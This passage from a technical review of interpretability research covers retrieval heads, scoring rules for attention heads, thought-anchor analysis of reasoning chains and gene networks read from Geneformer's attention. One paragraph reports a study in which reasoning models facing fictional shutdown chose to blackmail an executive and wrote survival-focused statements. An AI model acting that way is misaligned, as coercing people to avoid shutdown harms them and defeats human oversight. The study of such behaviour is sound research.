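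Two of the tasks were question answering, one with the answer in a single passage and the other requiring three linked facts. The heads' scores on these two tasks had a similarity of 0.84 in one model and 0.87 in the other. In the third task, the models had to give the numbers of the two documents that supported a claim. The scores for retrieving those numbers had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.74 with the question-answering scores. Zhao and colleagues also scored heads on whether they attended to the supporting text itself. These scores had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.28 with the other scores, although a slightly different scoring rule may explain some of the gap.

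On every task, masking the heads that scored highest for that task lowered performance more than masking random ones. So the score still identified important heads, as long as the experimenters recomputed it for each task.

A model could have the right heads and still perform poorly, however. One model, fine-tuned only on artificial lookup exercises, scored 0.48 on real questions, compared with 0.82 for a model fine-tuned on real ones. Zhao and colleagues took 71 retrieval heads that the two models shared and patched their outputs from the better model into the worse one. This raised the worse model's score to 0.73, while patching 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. The shared heads had therefore worked less well in the worse model. But when they fine-tuned all the layers instead of only the attention layers, a similar patch lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.33.

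The heads are also harder to isolate in some newer models. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that high retrieval scores were less concentrated in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to the ones it gave with its retrieval heads masked.

On a benchmark with texts of 128,000 tokens, this training raised Llama's average from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking random non-retrieval heads instead raised it only to 47.19. Qwen3's average rose from 44.73 to 45.62, but masking heads picked at random from the whole model raised it slightly more, to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3's unmasked heads compensated for the masked ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by holding the unmasked heads fixed. They also suspect that the needle test is less accurate for models that reason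 before answering, because it assumes that the answer comes first.

### Attention from the question to the passage

A head can also help with retrieval before the model has written anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, scored heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant passage:

$$S_{\text{query}} = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D} A_{ij}$$

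Here *q* is the set of tokens in the question and *D* is the set of tokens in the relevant passage. If each token of the question gives the passage a total attention weight of 0.3, the head scores 0.3. Unlike the retrieval score, this measure counts all the weight on the passage and does not use the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues computed it from 70 questions about long chat histories and called the highest-scoring heads query-focused retrieval heads.

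In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by Wu's score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads almost eliminated performance on the needle test. Masking Wu's 32 lowered it much less, even though Wu's heads had the apparent advantage of being scored on the needle test itself. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, masking 16 query-focused heads lowered performance more than masking 16 of Wu's, but the difference was smaller when 32 were masked.

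The original lesions therefore showed that heads with high retrieval scores matter, but not that they matter most. A possible reason is that the two kinds of head work in sequence. The query-focused heads may locate the passage, and others may then copy words from it. If so, removing the query-focused heads would also keep the copying heads from finding the words to copy. Recording the copying heads' attention after such a lesion would test this.

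The two selections differed in both scoring rule and data, so Zhang and colleagues also applied their rule to needle tests. They used the attention of 16 heads to find relevant messages in chat histories. The table shows the percentage of relevant messages found.

| Scoring rule and data used to choose the heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's rule, needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
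| Query-focused rule, needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused rule, chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Both changes helped, and in the Qwen model the new rule accounted for most of the improvement. But these results measure how well a head's attention points to a passage, not how much the model needs the head. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a method for generating text from long inputs, uses the query-focused heads because they work well across many subjects and tasks.

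### Literal and non-literal retrieval

The standard needle test measures literal retrieval, in which the model repeats words from the text. In non-literal retrieval, the model has to use the meaning of the text to find or produce the answer. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this with questions that share few words with the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

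Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) report in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that the top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on literal needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa, where ablating the head had no effect.

The way the score is calculated may explain part of the drop. In the literal test, the model can repeat the whole needle, but in NoLiMa the answer is only a name. If the needle has 12 tokens and the name is one of them, even a perfect head can score only about 0.08, because the score is divided by the needle's length. The null result for a single head is also weak evidence, since other heads may have compensated. But when Gema and colleagues ablated the five heads in Qwen3-8B with the highest retrieval scores on literal tests, the model's NoLiMa score did not fall either (0.401 before, 0.406 after).

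Gema and colleagues propose that a head can attend to the landmark while raising the logit of "Yuki". Wu's rule does not count this, because the attended token differs from the one the model writes. Gema and colleagues attribute the effect to the head's value and output matrices, which use information about the landmark to raise the name's logit. Mixing between positions is a simpler explanation for this example. "Yuki" comes before the landmark in the sentence, so heads in earlier layers may already have copied the name to the landmark's position.

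### Scoring a head by what it adds to the answer

Logit-contribution scoring, or LOCOS, measures how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer from each position in the text. It resembles the contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, but uses the direction of the answer instead of the direction of the head's own output. When the model writes the answer token *y* at position *i*, the head's contribution from position *j* is

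$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\,(d_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

Here *d<sub>y</sub>* is the vector by which the model multiplies its final running sum to get the logit of *y*. The score then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

where *n* is the length of the needle and *N* is the length of the whole text. The second term is what an average stretch of the remaining text would add if it were as long as the needle. Subtracting it cancels the contribution of a head that raises the answer's logit equally from everywhere. The final score is the average over all correct answer tokens.

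Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. A head gives a weight of only 0.08 to "Kiasma", a museum in Helsinki, but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" from that position. The whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of 4.47. Another head might give a landmark a weight of 0.30 but pass on a vector at right angles to the answer's direction, which adds nothing to the answer's logit. The second head would rank higher by attention weight, but the first ranks higher by LOCOS.

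### When attention gives the same result

Gema and colleagues prove that attention scoring is a special case of LOCOS. Suppose the factor *d<sub>y</sub>* · *W<sub>O</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* has the same value, *c*, at every position. Each contribution is then *c* times the attention weight, so the score becomes

$$S = c\left(M_{\text{needle}} - \frac{n}{N-n}\,M_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

where *M* is the total attention to each part of the text. Under this assumption, only the attention weights determine how a head's score varies from one text to another, as long as *c* stays the same. But researchers use these scores to rank heads, and *c* can differ between heads or even be negative. The two rankings are guaranteed to match only if all the heads have the same positive *c*.

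A separate proof covers Wu's rule, under three conditions:

- The head copies, meaning that the vector it passes on from a position raises the logit of the token at that position.
- The logit directions of different tokens are at right angles, so copying one token does not affect the logit of another.
- Nearly all of the head's attention is on a single position.

Under these conditions, a head can raise the answer's logit only by attending to the answer token. In a literal test, where that token appears mainly in the needle, the LOCOS contrast is positive at essentially the same steps where Wu's rule gives credit. In NoLiMa, the copying condition can fail because a head may attend to one word and raise the logit of another.

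This helps explain why the retrieval score worked on the test Wu and colleagues designed it for. But the proofs only relate one score to another, so researchers still need lesions to find out which heads the model depends on.

### Ablation results

Gema and colleagues lesioned each chosen head by replacing its query with the query's average over 50 trials. This disrupted only the head's selection of positions, making its attention roughly even regardless of the text.

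They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words match the correct answer in the same order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 NoLiMa trials that they had not used to choose the heads. Without ablation, the model scored 0.401.

| Heads ranked by | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu's score on literal tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
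| Wu's score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were ablated. Ablating 50 of Wu's heads did more damage than ablating any of the random sets, so Wu's heads mattered somewhat to NoLiMa, but they were far from the most important ones. Gema and colleagues ran the same test on five other models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in four of them and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

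Unlike Wu's score, LOCOS takes account of what a head passes on, and it compares the needle with the rest of the text instead of looking for matching tokens. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but replaced each contribution with the plain attention weight. Ablating the top 50 heads by this attention-only score lowered Qwen3-8B's result to 0.148. About half of LOCOS's advantage over Wu's score in this model therefore came from changing how the attention was used, without any information about values.

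In Qwen3-32B, the full method, LOCOS, was much better than the attention-only version, whose heads left a score of 0.346 when ablated. The two were about equal in two other models, and the attention-only version did better in Gemma-3-27B. Ablating 20 heads there lowered the score to 0.118 when they were chosen by attention alone, but only to 0.369 when they were chosen by LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the value and output matrices makes the selection more reliable across models, not that it always finds more important heads. Much of the failure on NoLiMa came from requiring a matching token, and attention weights were still quite informative when used differently.

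### Whether the lesions are specific to retrieval

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so one could object that ablating them would obviously lower that logit. To address this objection, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mostly from outside the needle, and found that performance stayed close to normal.

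This control is imperfect because a head can also get a negative score when what it reads from the needle lowers the answer's logit. Disabling such a head should, if anything, help the model. A better control would use heads that raise the answer's logit just as much in total, but by reading other parts of the text.

Results on other tasks are better evidence that the effect is specific. Ablating the LOCOS heads barely affected the models' ability to match cities with countries, answer questions about well-known facts or do simple sums. It impaired performance on the literal needle test in five of the six models, though less than it impaired NoLiMa performance. The heads therefore seem to serve retrieval in general, with some shared between literal and non-literal retrieval.

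In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 LOCOS heads also lowered accuracy on two benchmarks that were not used to choose the heads. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where a model might have to work out where a football is after several people have carried it around.

Results in the other models were more mixed. Ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, ablating Wu's heads caused a larger drop in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because combining facts involves both kinds of retrieval. On BABILong, ablating Wu's heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

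Gema and colleagues also scored heads one at a time in two models by patching activations into runs with the needle removed or scrambled. Only two of the top ten heads by patching score in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the LOCOS top ten. LOCOS misses heads whose output affects the answer only after later layers have processed it, and patching a single head can miss one that works only together with others. They therefore treat the top LOCOS heads as important collectively, without claiming that the model depends on each one.

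## Sentences in a chain of reasoning

A model can also draw on text it wrote itself. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the question and on everything written so far, so an early sentence can influence all the later ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that a few sentences steer much of the rest, and that these usually set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

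They looked for such sentences by resampling them, finding heads that attend to them, and blocking attention to them. Most of the work used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

### Resampling a sentence

To resample a sentence, the experimenters cut the chain just before it and let the model continue. The question and the earlier sentences stay the same, but the model writes a new sentence in that place and then a new continuation, all the way to an answer. They ran 100 such continuations for each sentence, and another 100 that kept the original sentence. Counterfactual importance is the difference between the two sets of answers:

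$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of answers when the chain keeps sentence *S*, and *p*(*A′*) is the distribution when another sentence *T* replaces it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If 80% of the answers are right with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement, and all the wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.38. The condition *T* ≉ *S* excludes replacements that mean the same as the original.

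One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five hexadecimal digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero does not count. The share of continuations that reach the right answer keeps falling from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, a suggestion to convert the number to decimal.

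Earlier researchers often interrupted the chain and made the model answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the conversion. It also ranks calculations highest, whereas resampling ranks planning and expressions of doubt above calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a calculation may carry out an earlier plan, so the model would have written it anyway. For the same reason, resampling a calculation seldom produces anything different, so the estimate of its importance rests on a few continuations and is noisy.

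Resampling can also measure how much one sentence changes the probability that a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, will appear. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

### Receiver heads

The group searched for receiver heads using attention weights alone, without changing the text or the model. For each head, they averaged the weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences, then scored each sentence by the average weight it gets from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate this attention on a few sentences. The group measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. In a chain of 100 sentences, a head's kurtosis would be about 98 if all this attention went to one sentence, and 1 if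 it were divided equally among 50. Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis.

A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the receiver-head role is fairly stable across problems. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads.

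A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention weights must sum to 1, and a late sentence shares them with more earlier text, which lowers its score. It is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. The group found no sign that position explained its results, but corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

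Blocking keeps the whole chain as the model wrote it, including everything after the chosen sentence. The experimenters stop all later tokens from attending to that sentence, in every head and layer, and run the model over the text again. At each later token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block, then average its logarithm over each later sentence. A high average means the block changed the model's predictions in that later sentence.

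Blocking a sentence mostly captures its direct effects. Suppose sentence 5 leads to sentence 6, and sentence 7 uses only sentence 6. Blocking sentence 5 doesn't affect sentence 7, because sentence 6 is still available, but resampling sentence 5 may change both sentences 6 and 7.

In the hexadecimal problem, sentence 12 casts doubt on the 20-bit answer. Blocking it markedly affected a much later sentence that gives the answer as 19 bits and another that attributes the discrepancy to the leading zeros. Bogdan and colleagues warn that such a gap never occurs in a model's normal use, so they compared the results with those from resampling.

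### How far the measures agree

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 chains, and blocking correlated positively with resampling in 19. Bogdan and colleagues describe the correlation for attention as weak to moderate but consistent. They consider the correlations for blocking substantial, given that blocking and resampling measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. The resampling figures in the table also measure effects on later sentences, so they don't show how well attention predicts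 a sentence's effect on the answer.

The only comparison between attention and counterfactual importance is by type of sentence. Planning sentences and expressions of doubt ranked high on both, and a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results. Sentences that check earlier work also drew heavy attention from receiver heads but had low counterfactual importance. They tend to come in the second half of a chain, when the answer may be nearly settled.

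Attention takes much less compute to measure than the effect of resampling, and other researchers have started to use attention alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, identifies a chain's "thought anchors" by their receiver-head attention.

### A sentence that is easy to replace

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 3 boxes of 12 plus 5 loose ones, and the model writes:

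1. The boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pencils.
2. Adding the loose ones gives 36 + 5 = 41.
3. As a check, 41 − 5 = 36, which matches the boxes.
4. The answer is 41.

Sentences 2 and 3 both use the 36 from sentence 1, so they may well attend strongly to it. Blocking that attention would probably also change the model's predictions, because the model would have to work out 36 again from the question.

Resampling gives a different result. The model might replace sentence 1 with "Start with the 5 loose pencils" and then write "The boxes add 3 × 12 = 36, which makes 41". Suppose 98% of continuations reach 41 with the original sentence and 97% without it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The importance of sentence 1 is then only 0.002. The answer depends on the multiplication but not on sentence 1, because the model will multiply at some point whatever it writes first.

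### When the lost content comes back

Resampling replaces a sentence with text the model would plausibly write, so the rest of the computation runs on normal input. But while a silenced neuron or a zeroed head stays disabled for the whole test, a resampled sentence's content can return to the chain. A later sentence may restore it, much as other heads can replace a removed one. A low score can therefore mean either that the content didn't matter or that a later sentence restored it.

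In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases. They gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which company emails reveal that the model faces shutdown and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail. They resampled each sentence until its content stopped reappearing, and called the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

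All types of sentence seemed about equally important with ordinary resampling, but planning sentences scored higher than the others on the stricter measure. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003.

But the stricter measure selects continuations by what happens after the replacement. A chain in which no plan to blackmail reappears is unlikely to end in blackmail, so the selection probably produces part of the high score for planning. The low score for survival statements is harder to explain this way.

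Macar and colleagues also tested whether the inserted text has to be plausible. They added sentences that expressed things such as doubt or ethical concern. These changed the blackmail rate much more when the model had generated them at that point than when the experimenters wrote them or took them from another chain. Results on maths problems were less clear. There, the model carried on as before after 32% of the sentences it had generated, but after only 9% of the handwritten ones.

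### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also removed receiver heads and measured accuracy on 32 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer. The intact model solved 64.1%.

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

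Removing 128 heads of either kind did not significantly change accuracy, and at 256 the gap between receiver and control heads is well within the margin of error. At 512, accuracy fell by 36.4 points without the receiver heads and by 26.8 without the controls. That gap is statistically significant, but only about a quarter of the loss is specific to receiver heads. In some late layers more than half of the heads counted as receivers, so the two sets overlapped there, which may have narrowed the gap.

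The experiment also tests the heads rather than the sentences they favour. To try to connect the two, a small follow-up removed 20 receiver heads and measured the sentences' counterfactual importance again. Planning sentences became more important and calculations less important, while removing 20 random heads lowered the importance of most sentence types. But the follow-up used only one maths problem and 12 continuations, too few to distinguish these changes from chance.

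Damage to reasoning can also have little connection to any particular step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) chose attention heads by patching and found that zeroing them generally reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random heads. Some of the damaged runs produced text that resembled reasoning but never stated an answer. Others mixed in names and quantities from the worked example in the prompt.

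### Larger tests of single sentences

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time, keeps the rest of the chain, and records how much less probable each later sentence becomes. To test a measure's ranking of sentences, they removed up to 20% of the preceding sentences, starting with the highest ranked, and measured how much a later sentence's probability fell.

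AttriCoT beat the blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. On school mathematics, it led the better version of that method by 3% to 19%. The test favours AttriCoT, however, because it uses the same operation and outcome as AttriCoT's own scores. Wei and colleagues also tried zeroing the attention to a sentence in a single layer and estimating the effect with a short approximation of the rest of the model. This method did less than about half as well as AttriCoT, but it is a much cruder lesion than blocking attention everywhere.

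These tests measure how well the model predicts text it has already written. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) looked at the final answer instead, using five models and two sets of maths problems. The researchers deleted single steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them, or averaged their activations over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on whether the model got the right answer.

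They attribute this to redundancy in the chains. Another reason is that deleting a step from a finished chain leaves in place all the text it led to. If the suggestion to convert 66666 to decimal were deleted, the model could still read the whole conversion. Resampling also removes that text, so it can show that a plan matters when deletion would not.

Nikankin and colleagues then took the part of each chain up to the point where the model could first give the right answer, and removed many of its steps. They kept a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened chain remained reasonably probable. Removing steps in an order set by gradients left an average of 18% to 31% of them, depending on the model and problem set. A random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chain and judged which steps mattered,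 31% to 43% remained, so its judgement was a worse guide than a random order.

A small classifier trained on a model's activations during a step could tell important steps from removable ones about 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. It could do this before the model had written any later steps. But training it required the results of removals, as did AT2's use of attention weights.

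## Gene networks read from attention

Some researchers in biology use attention weights as evidence about living cells as well as about the model. They take strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

### Cells as texts

The cells of a body carry nearly the same genes but use them to different degrees. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures this by counting the RNA copies of thousands of genes in one cell. Biologists call the amount of RNA from a gene its expression.

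Geneformer and scGPT are widely used transformers, each trained on data from about 30 million cells. They process a cell like a text, with genes as the words. Geneformer takes a cell's genes ranked from highest to lowest expression, while scGPT takes each gene together with its expression value. During training, each model predicts hidden genes or values from the rest.

According to Geneformer's documentation, the model encoded the hierarchy of gene networks in its attention weights, although it was not given that hierarchy in training. A review, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, describes Geneformer and scGPT as using attention to infer which genes regulate which. *scPRINT*, which presents another model of this kind, explains how to extract a network from scGPT. The researcher averages the attention weights over the heads of the last layer and over many cells, which gives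 one number for each ordered pair of genes. The pairs with the highest numbers become the links of the network.

### Two questions that need two experiments

One gene regulates another if changing the first changes the expression of the second. Often the first gene codes for a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA near the second gene and turns its expression up or down.

Suppose a factor C switches on genes A and B, but neither affects the other. The expression of A and B then rises and falls together from cell to cell, so a model can predict A by attending to B. Removing the head that attends to B would make the model worse at predicting A, so the head matters for the prediction. But silencing B in a cell would leave A unchanged. Silencing C would change both, although C might get little attention if its own RNA hardly varies between cells. Even if B did regulate A, attention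 would not show which gene regulates the other, because a target can help predict its regulator just as well.

To find out whether one gene affects another, biologists lesion the cell. They can do this on a large scale with CRISPR interference, which silences a chosen gene, and then sequence the cells' RNA to see which other genes' activity has changed.

There is some reason to expect these models to rely on genes like B. Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues report in *Genes Are Not Words* that single-cell models fill in hidden genes from a few closely correlated genes instead of learning the overall state of the cell.

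### Attention against gene-silencing experiments

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, compared attention with the results of such experiments. The main test used Geneformer and covered 280 genes silenced in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention between them and that gene, averaged over 2,000 normal cells and all the heads of layer 13. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that changed after the silencing should rank near the top.

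The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that did not. This is the same calculation as choice probability in the monkey experiments, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Attention scored 0.704, and plain correlation between the two genes' expression, computed without a model, scored 0.703.

Kendiukhov also tried three rankings that use only a gene's own statistics: how much its expression varies between cells, its average expression, and how often sequencing fails to detect it. The table compares them with attention in K562 and in RPE1, a retinal cell line.

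| Genes ranked by | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How often the gene goes undetected | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance of expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenter silences, so it cannot show which gene regulates which. It still beats attention easily, because some genes change readily, or visibly, after almost any disturbance. A score of 0.704 therefore no longer looks like evidence of regulation once one compares it with a ranking that ignores the silenced gene.

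In RPE1, attention did clearly better than correlation but worse than each of the three simple rankings, and adding it to them again brought no improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that attention in these cells is a better proxy for gene-level statistics than correlation, but not a better guide to regulation. Whether attention beats correlation also varies across experiments. In K562, attention from layer 15 scored 0.743, slightly ahead of correlation, but in experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

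One result suggests that attention may hold a little more information than this. Kendiukhov matched each K562 gene that changed with five unchanged genes of similar average expression, variance and detection rate. Attention still separated the changed genes from the unchanged ones with a score of 0.609, but adding it to the gene-level statistics again gave no improvement. Either the matching was imperfect, or attention carries a weak signal that the combined model could not use.

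To check that the analysis could detect a pairwise signal, Kendiukhov ran it on simulated cells with a known regulatory network. Adding pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation equalised the variance of all the genes, which removed the strongest competing predictor. The result therefore shows only that the analysis detects a strong pairwise signal when gene-level statistics are useless. Detection is harder in the real data, where the pairwise signal may be weak and gene-level statistics are very strong predictors.

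### Links that biologists already know

Gene silencing is an imperfect test of direct regulation because it also changes genes that the silenced gene controls only through other genes. A real link may also produce no visible change if the cell compensates for the loss, much as a backup head can hide the role of a removed one. Kendiukhov therefore tests the recovery of known regulatory links separately, using TRRUST, a database of links between transcription factors and their targets.

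According to the preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), attention from layer 15 of Geneformer did better than correlation in K562 cells, scoring 0.750 against 0.649. The earliest layer was best at finding proteins that physically interact, and later layers were better at finding regulation. For each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets among the genes tested, layer 13 ranked those targets above chance, with an average score of 0.654.

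How much of this is specific to particular gene pairs depends on the control. After Kendiukhov removed the similarity between two genes' expression, 97% of the association at layer 15 remained, so attention does not reflect only that correlation. In a different analysis that removed general expression statistics, the score for known links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while the score for correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. The tested genes included only 175 known links. According to the preprint's title, attention captures co-expression "rather than unique regulatory signal". Kendiukhov drops this claim in the journal version and accepts that attention contains some information about direct regulation, which fits the data better.

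Kendiukhov proposes sorting the cells into groups of similar type and scoring the links within each group, so that averaging across all cells does not hide a link present in only one type. The article reports up to 1.85 times better recovery of known links and attributes this to brain data, but the preprint's supplement gives the same ratio for a simulation. With Geneformer's real attention in brain cells, grouping raised the score of one weak layer from 0.529 to 0.590 but left the best layer at 0.694.

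Another variant took value vectors into account by scoring two genes on how similar the heads' outputs were at their positions. It did worse than plain attention, at 0.587. But two positions can receive similar information without either passing anything to the other. A fairer test would use a measure of what one token adds to another's output, such as the contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone.

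### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov next ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one's attention matched TRRUST. If the best-matching heads encode what the model learned about gene regulation, removing them should lower its score on the gene-silencing test. The table shows the effect of zeroing these heads, random heads, or some of the MLP layers. The intact model scored 0.704.

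| Part of Geneformer removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | +0.0002 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | −0.0003 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | −0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| MLP layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLP layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLP layer 8 | −0.0053 |

None of the changes from removing "regulatory" heads was statistically significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but clearly significant drop. Kendiukhov infers that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly through the network.

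The random controls do not support the first inference. Removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, and the effect was smaller than that of removing the top 50 "regulatory" heads. The outcome seems to depend on which heads are in the random set, and a single set of 20 may have included one or two that mattered.

### Where the score is read out

The larger problem is that Kendiukhov computes the score from Geneformer's attention weights. The model does not predict the result of silencing a gene in this test, so a lesion can change the score only by changing those weights, in whichever layer they come from.

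The methods do not name that layer for the lesion experiments, but it was probably layer 13. Layer 13's score of 0.704 matches the baseline in those experiments, while layer 15 would have given a baseline of 0.743. Layer 13 was also the study's main layer, chosen in advance because its attention best matched known links in brain tissue.

If so, several of the lesions could not have changed the score, even if the parts they removed matter to the model. Within each layer, attention comes before the MLP, so the model has already computed the attention weights in layer 13 by the time it reaches that layer's MLP or the heads of layer 14.

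This would explain the exact zeros in the table. Removing MLP layers 13 to 15 disturbed the model's internal vectors more than any other lesion Kendiukhov checked this way, yet the score stayed the same to four decimal places. A measure taken after those layers would almost certainly have changed a little. Removing MLP layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did change the score.

The same explanation may apply to many of the "regulatory" heads. Kendiukhov does not report which layers they are in, but attention matches TRRUST best in the late layers, so a good share of them are probably in layer 14 or above. A second ranking favoured late layers even more, because it multiplied each head's match with TRRUST by its layer's score on the gene-silencing test. Removing the top 5 or top 10 heads on that ranking did not change the score at all. Random heads are drawn from all 18 layers, numbered from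 0, so about 14 of every 20 come before layer 13 and can affect that layer. This alone could make random heads look more important than the "regulatory" ones.

Some of the "regulatory" heads must come early enough to affect the score, since removing the top 5, 20 or 50 changed it slightly. For those heads, the null result shows that layer 13's attention can rank the affected genes about equally well without them.

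One of Kendiukhov's own checks suggests that the model does use the "regulatory" heads, despite the null result. To check that the lesions had an effect, Kendiukhov measured how far they shifted the model's final logits. Replacing the attention of ten "regulatory" heads with equal weights shifted the logits 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. Kendiukhov takes this as proof that the lesions were strong enough and the null result is therefore genuine. But a lesion in layer 15 can disrupt the final output without changing the attention in layer 13. The logits are a better measure of whether a head matters to the model, and by that measure the "regulatory" heads matter more than random ones. The comparison may favour late heads, which are closer to the output, and a shift in logits does not necessarily reduce accuracy. A direct test would remove the heads and count how many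 hidden genes the model still fills in correctly.

Heads in Geneformer may well be able to replace one another, and Kendiukhov (2026) argues for this from other experiments in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. But the exact zeros are not evidence for it. They also don't support the suggestion that the computation takes place in the value vectors and MLP layers, because a lesion that cannot affect the readout would give the same result wherever the computation takes place.

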